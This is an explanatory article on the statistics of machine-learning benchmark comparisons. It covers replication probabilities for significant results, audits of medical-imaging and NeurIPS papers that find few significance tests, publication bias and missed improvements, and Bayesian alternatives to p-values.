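If a benchmark experiment gives a p-value just below 0.05, an exact repetition on new data has about a 50% chance of being significant again. Berrar (2024) derives this for comparisons over several datasets and for cross-validation in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*. It matches the observed power of a result exactly on the threshold.

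Berrar checked the formulas on artificial data. In one experiment, he compared two identical classifiers by 10-fold cross-validation, but gave one of them the correct answers for a small percentage of the test cases. Changing this percentage changed the size of its real advantage. He repeated each comparison 1,000 times with new data, using Nadeau and Bengio's corrected test.

| Answers revealed | p-value of the average result | Repetitions that were significant |
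|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.034 | 50% |
| 4% | 0.021 | 70% |
| 7% | 0.004 | 97% |

Across four such studies, a replication rate of about 95% corresponded to an average p-value of 0.003, and Berrar recommends aiming for p-values around that level. Some tests need a smaller p-value to reach the same rate. For a test based on the normal distribution, such as McNemar's with many disagreements, a 95% replication rate requires a measured gap of 1.96 + 1.64 = 3.60 standard errors, or a p-value of about 0.0003. By the same calculation, p = 0.003 gives a replication rate of only about 84%.

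These estimates, like observed power in general, assume that the measured difference is close to the true one. Berrar calculates that if one classifier beats another on 29 of 44 datasets (p = 0.049), the estimated chance of replication is 57%, but the 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 99%. In one group of 1,000 simulated experiments he ran, about 54% were significant on a simple count of wins. Yet 90 of them happened to give 18 wins out of 20 (p = 0.0004), and anyone who had run one of those would have expected the result to replicate almost every time.

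Published results should replicate less often than their point estimates suggest, because publication favours lucky results. In the example with 1,000 ideas, repeating all 125 announced improvements at 80% power would confirm 64 true ones and about two false ones, or 53% of the total. At 30% power, repeating the 75 announced improvements would confirm about 11, or 15%, although 40% of them are real. A failed repetition of the same size is therefore weak evidence against a claim, and a useful replication needs more runs or questions than the original.

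If the researchers in the example use a two-sided threshold of 0.003 with the same amount of data, the share of their claims that are false falls from 36% to 4%, but the number of real improvements they miss rises from 20 to 69 out of 100. They need about 2.3 times as much data to restore the power to 80% at this threshold.

### An audit of 347 medical-imaging papers

The figures so far come from models of research. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) instead examined actual papers, covering all 347 on image classification and segmentation from the 2023 edition of MICCAI, the main conference on medical image computing. Segmentation means marking a region such as a tumour. It is usually scored with the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the marked region overlaps the true one on a scale from 0 to 1.

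| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 126 | 221 |
| Papers that used a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median lead of the best method over the second | 0.01 in accuracy | 0.01 in Dice |
| Papers with enough data to estimate the risk of a false claim | 43 | 131 |
| Of these, risk above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Of these, risk above 30% | 58% | 25% |

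More than 80% of the papers printed the best result in bold and claimed that the new method outperformed others. For the last two rows, Christodoulou and colleagues calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first, given the published scores. They estimate that bringing this probability below 5% for a lead of 0.01 would require at least 4,000 test images in a classification paper, eight times the median, and 620 in a segmentation paper, ten times the median. Segmentation needs fewer images because each one gives a graded score instead of a right or wrong answer.

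The 86% is the share of papers whose risk of a false claim exceeds 5%, not the share of claims that are false. If every paper had a 10% risk, all of them would exceed the threshold, but only one claim in ten would be false.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the share of claims that are false. The risk that a claim is false cannot exceed 50%, because the method that scored higher is more likely to be the better one. Of the classification papers, 58% have a risk between 30% and 50%, 28% have one between 5% and 30%, and 14% have one below 5%. The average risk is therefore between 19% and 38%. The same calculation for segmentation gives 9% to 23%. On the audit's assumptions, most of the claims are true, but a large minority are false.

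Those assumptions matter because the noise in a comparison depends on how often the two classifiers disagree, which papers hardly ever report. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore assumed that the two classifiers were both right on 67% of the images, the median in a separate collection of 12 imaging tasks. Where a paper's scores made this impossible, they used the nearest possible value.

For two accurate classifiers, the nearest possible value is the most pessimistic one. Two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 89% must both be right on at least 79% of the images. The audit would use exactly 79%, which implies that they never make an error on the same image, although real classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult cases. This applies to every pair with an average accuracy above 83.5%. For classifiers with accuracies below 67%, the assumption is too optimistic, since it implies that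 the better classifier is right on every image that the other gets right.

| 90% against 89% accuracy | Errors never coincide | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which they disagree | 21% | 9% |
| Risk of a false claim with 500 images | 31% | 23% |
| Images needed for a risk below 5% | 5,700 | 2,500 |

The more realistic assumption lowers the risk, but the risk is still far above 5% for a typical lead on a typical test set. Christodoulou and colleagues also repeated their analysis with other values, including one where both models are right on 83% of images, and reached the same conclusion. The main finding therefore holds, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

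The calculation also starts from a flat prior, which treats large and small differences, in either direction, as equally plausible before the experiment. The resulting probability is close to a one-sided p-value. The true risk is higher if most new methods bring little or no gain, or if researchers tried several versions and reported the best. It is also higher if training noise affected the ranking, because the calculation covers only data noise. The risk is lower in a field where most ideas work. The 86% comes from only 43 papers, a third of the classification papers in the audit, and sampling error alone gives it a 95% interval of roughly 73% to 93%.

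### Other audits and replications

Audits of other parts of machine learning also find few statistical tests. *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) examined 121 papers on prediction methods from the 2017 NeurIPS conference. Only 3% made a formal statistical comparison, and the 32% that reported confidence intervals did not explain how they calculated them. Only 55% compared the new method with a state-of-the-art competitor, and 9% with an uninformed baseline such as guessing.

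The shares in the MICCAI audit are higher, but the two audits cover different fields and use different criteria, so they do not show that practice improved between 2017 and 2023. Williams wrote in 2026 that one of five papers he had recently reviewed for a leading conference handled model comparison satisfactorily.

A claimed improvement can be real even if no one tested its significance. Card and colleagues estimated that about half of the claimed gains on the GLUE language tasks would have been significant. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the average published improvement was about two standard deviations of a single run's score. This is larger than typical noise, but could partly result from selection.

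Direct replications would be better evidence. Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-tests of reasoning models and the comparison of new optimizers with a well-tuned AdamW both found much smaller gains than the original papers had reported. But these researchers chose areas where they already had reasons for doubt, so their results show that large exaggerations happen but don't give a failure rate for machine learning as a whole. Estimating that rate would require drawing published claims at random and repeating each with enough data to detect a gain much smaller than the published one.

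### Why missed improvements leave almost no record

Other researchers can test a false claim once it is published, but a useful idea that fails its first test usually disappears. Journals and conferences prefer positive results (publication bias), so even researchers who write up a failure may not be able to publish it.

In the example with 30% power, 70 of the 100 useful ideas end up among 925 nonsignificant results. That is about one in 13, and nothing distinguishes them from the others. Finding them would mean retesting all 925 ideas, which hardly anyone would consider a good use of computing time. With 80% power, only 20 useful ideas end up among 875 nonsignificant results.

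Publication bias causes exaggeration and missed improvements at the same time. Suppose six teams each test a method with a true lead of 2.5 points, using 500 questions per model. On average, one team finds a significant lead, of about 6 points, and publishes it. The other five conclude that the method does not work and don't publish. If all six published, the average of their results would be close to the true lead, with a standard error of about 1 point. That average would be significant about 70% of the time, compared with 17% for each test alone.

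This is also why no audit of published papers can count missed improvements. Auditors can estimate the power of published comparisons, but unpublished ones may have been smaller or tested less promising ideas. Measuring the type-II error rate would require complete records of attempted experiments, and someone would also have to repeat a random sample of the failures with much more data.

### The case for Bayesian comparison

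A significance test does not account for the proportion of ideas that work, but a Bayesian analysis can include it through the prior. Benavoli and colleagues developed Bayesian versions of several standard tests, including the corrected t-test for overlapping splits and the signed-ranks test for comparisons across datasets.

Suppose a new model leads by 6 points in the 500-question example, with a standard error of 2.5 points, and differences of up to 1 point do not matter. The table compares a flat prior with a sceptical one, in which true differences are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points.

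| | Flat prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated lead | 6.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Probability that the new model is better by more than 1 point | 98% | 80% |
| Probability that the difference is within 1 point | 2% | 18% |
| Probability that the new model is worse by more than 1 point | 0.3% | 2% |

With the sceptical prior, the analysis combines the measured lead with the expectation of a small one, and gives the expectation more weight when the data are noisy. If true differences between models follow this prior, the estimates are correct on average even among results selected for being significant, so the analysis corrects for exaggeration, which p-values and ordinary confidence intervals do not.

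Under the rule that Williams describes, with a required probability of 95%, the flat prior supports a claim of superiority but the sceptical prior does not. One objection is that researchers could choose the prior that gives the result they want. With many datasets, a hierarchical model can reduce this freedom by estimating the spread of true differences from the data. A prior based on published gains would be too optimistic because of publication bias.

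A flat prior avoids the choice but loses most of the benefit. Christodoulou and colleagues note that the formula then resembles that of an ordinary test and only the interpretation differs. The error rates are also similar. Suppose a researcher checks the results after each of five batches of runs and announces a winner as soon as one method has a 97.5% probability of being better. If the methods are equal, the researcher will still announce a winner in about 14% of comparisons, just as with repeated 5% tests. Even with repeated checking, the probabilities are correct on average over many comparisons if the prior matches the distribution of true differences, but a flat prior does not match any realistic set of ideas.

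In practice, it may be best to report the result under more than one prior, all chosen in advance. If the claim holds under both a flat prior and a reasonably sceptical one, readers can accept it without agreeing on how many ideas work. If the two priors lead to different conclusions, as in the table, the experiment was too small to settle the question.

### Do significance tests give only a “veneer of rigor”?

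Before his work on replication, Berrar argued more generally that significance tests often give comparisons of classifiers only a "veneer of rigor". One of his reasons is that a p-value depends on the researcher's plans as well as on the data. Suppose two researchers each compare a new classifier with an old one on the same six datasets, and both see five wins followed by a loss. The first had planned to use all six datasets, so the one-sided p-value is the chance of at least five wins in six, 7/64 or about 0.11. The second had planned to stop at the first loss, so the p-value is the chance that the first five results are all wins, 1/32 or about 0.03. At the usual 0.05 level, the result is significant only for the second researcher.

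Many Bayesians find this absurd because the data are identical. But anyone who wants to control the rate of false claims has to account for the stopping rule. Although the example shows that a p-value is not a pure measure of evidence, it doesn't show that the error rates are wrong.

The criticism is more convincing when applied to how people use tests. A small p-value does not correct for a badly tuned baseline or a score selected from 50 attempts, and it may lead readers to trust such a comparison more than they should. Berrar prefers to show the size of the difference with intervals at every confidence level, so that readers can judge which values fit the data. Intervals avoid the sharp cutoff at 0.05, but selection and unequal tuning bias them too.

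Király and colleagues accept many of the criticisms of significance tests, but reply that these criticisms concern misuse and do not remove the need for a quantitative comparison. The audits support this reply, because most of the papers they cover put a number in bold instead of running a test. Berrar himself conceded in 2024 that abandoning significance tests seems unrealistic, and he proposed replication probabilities as a complement to p-values.
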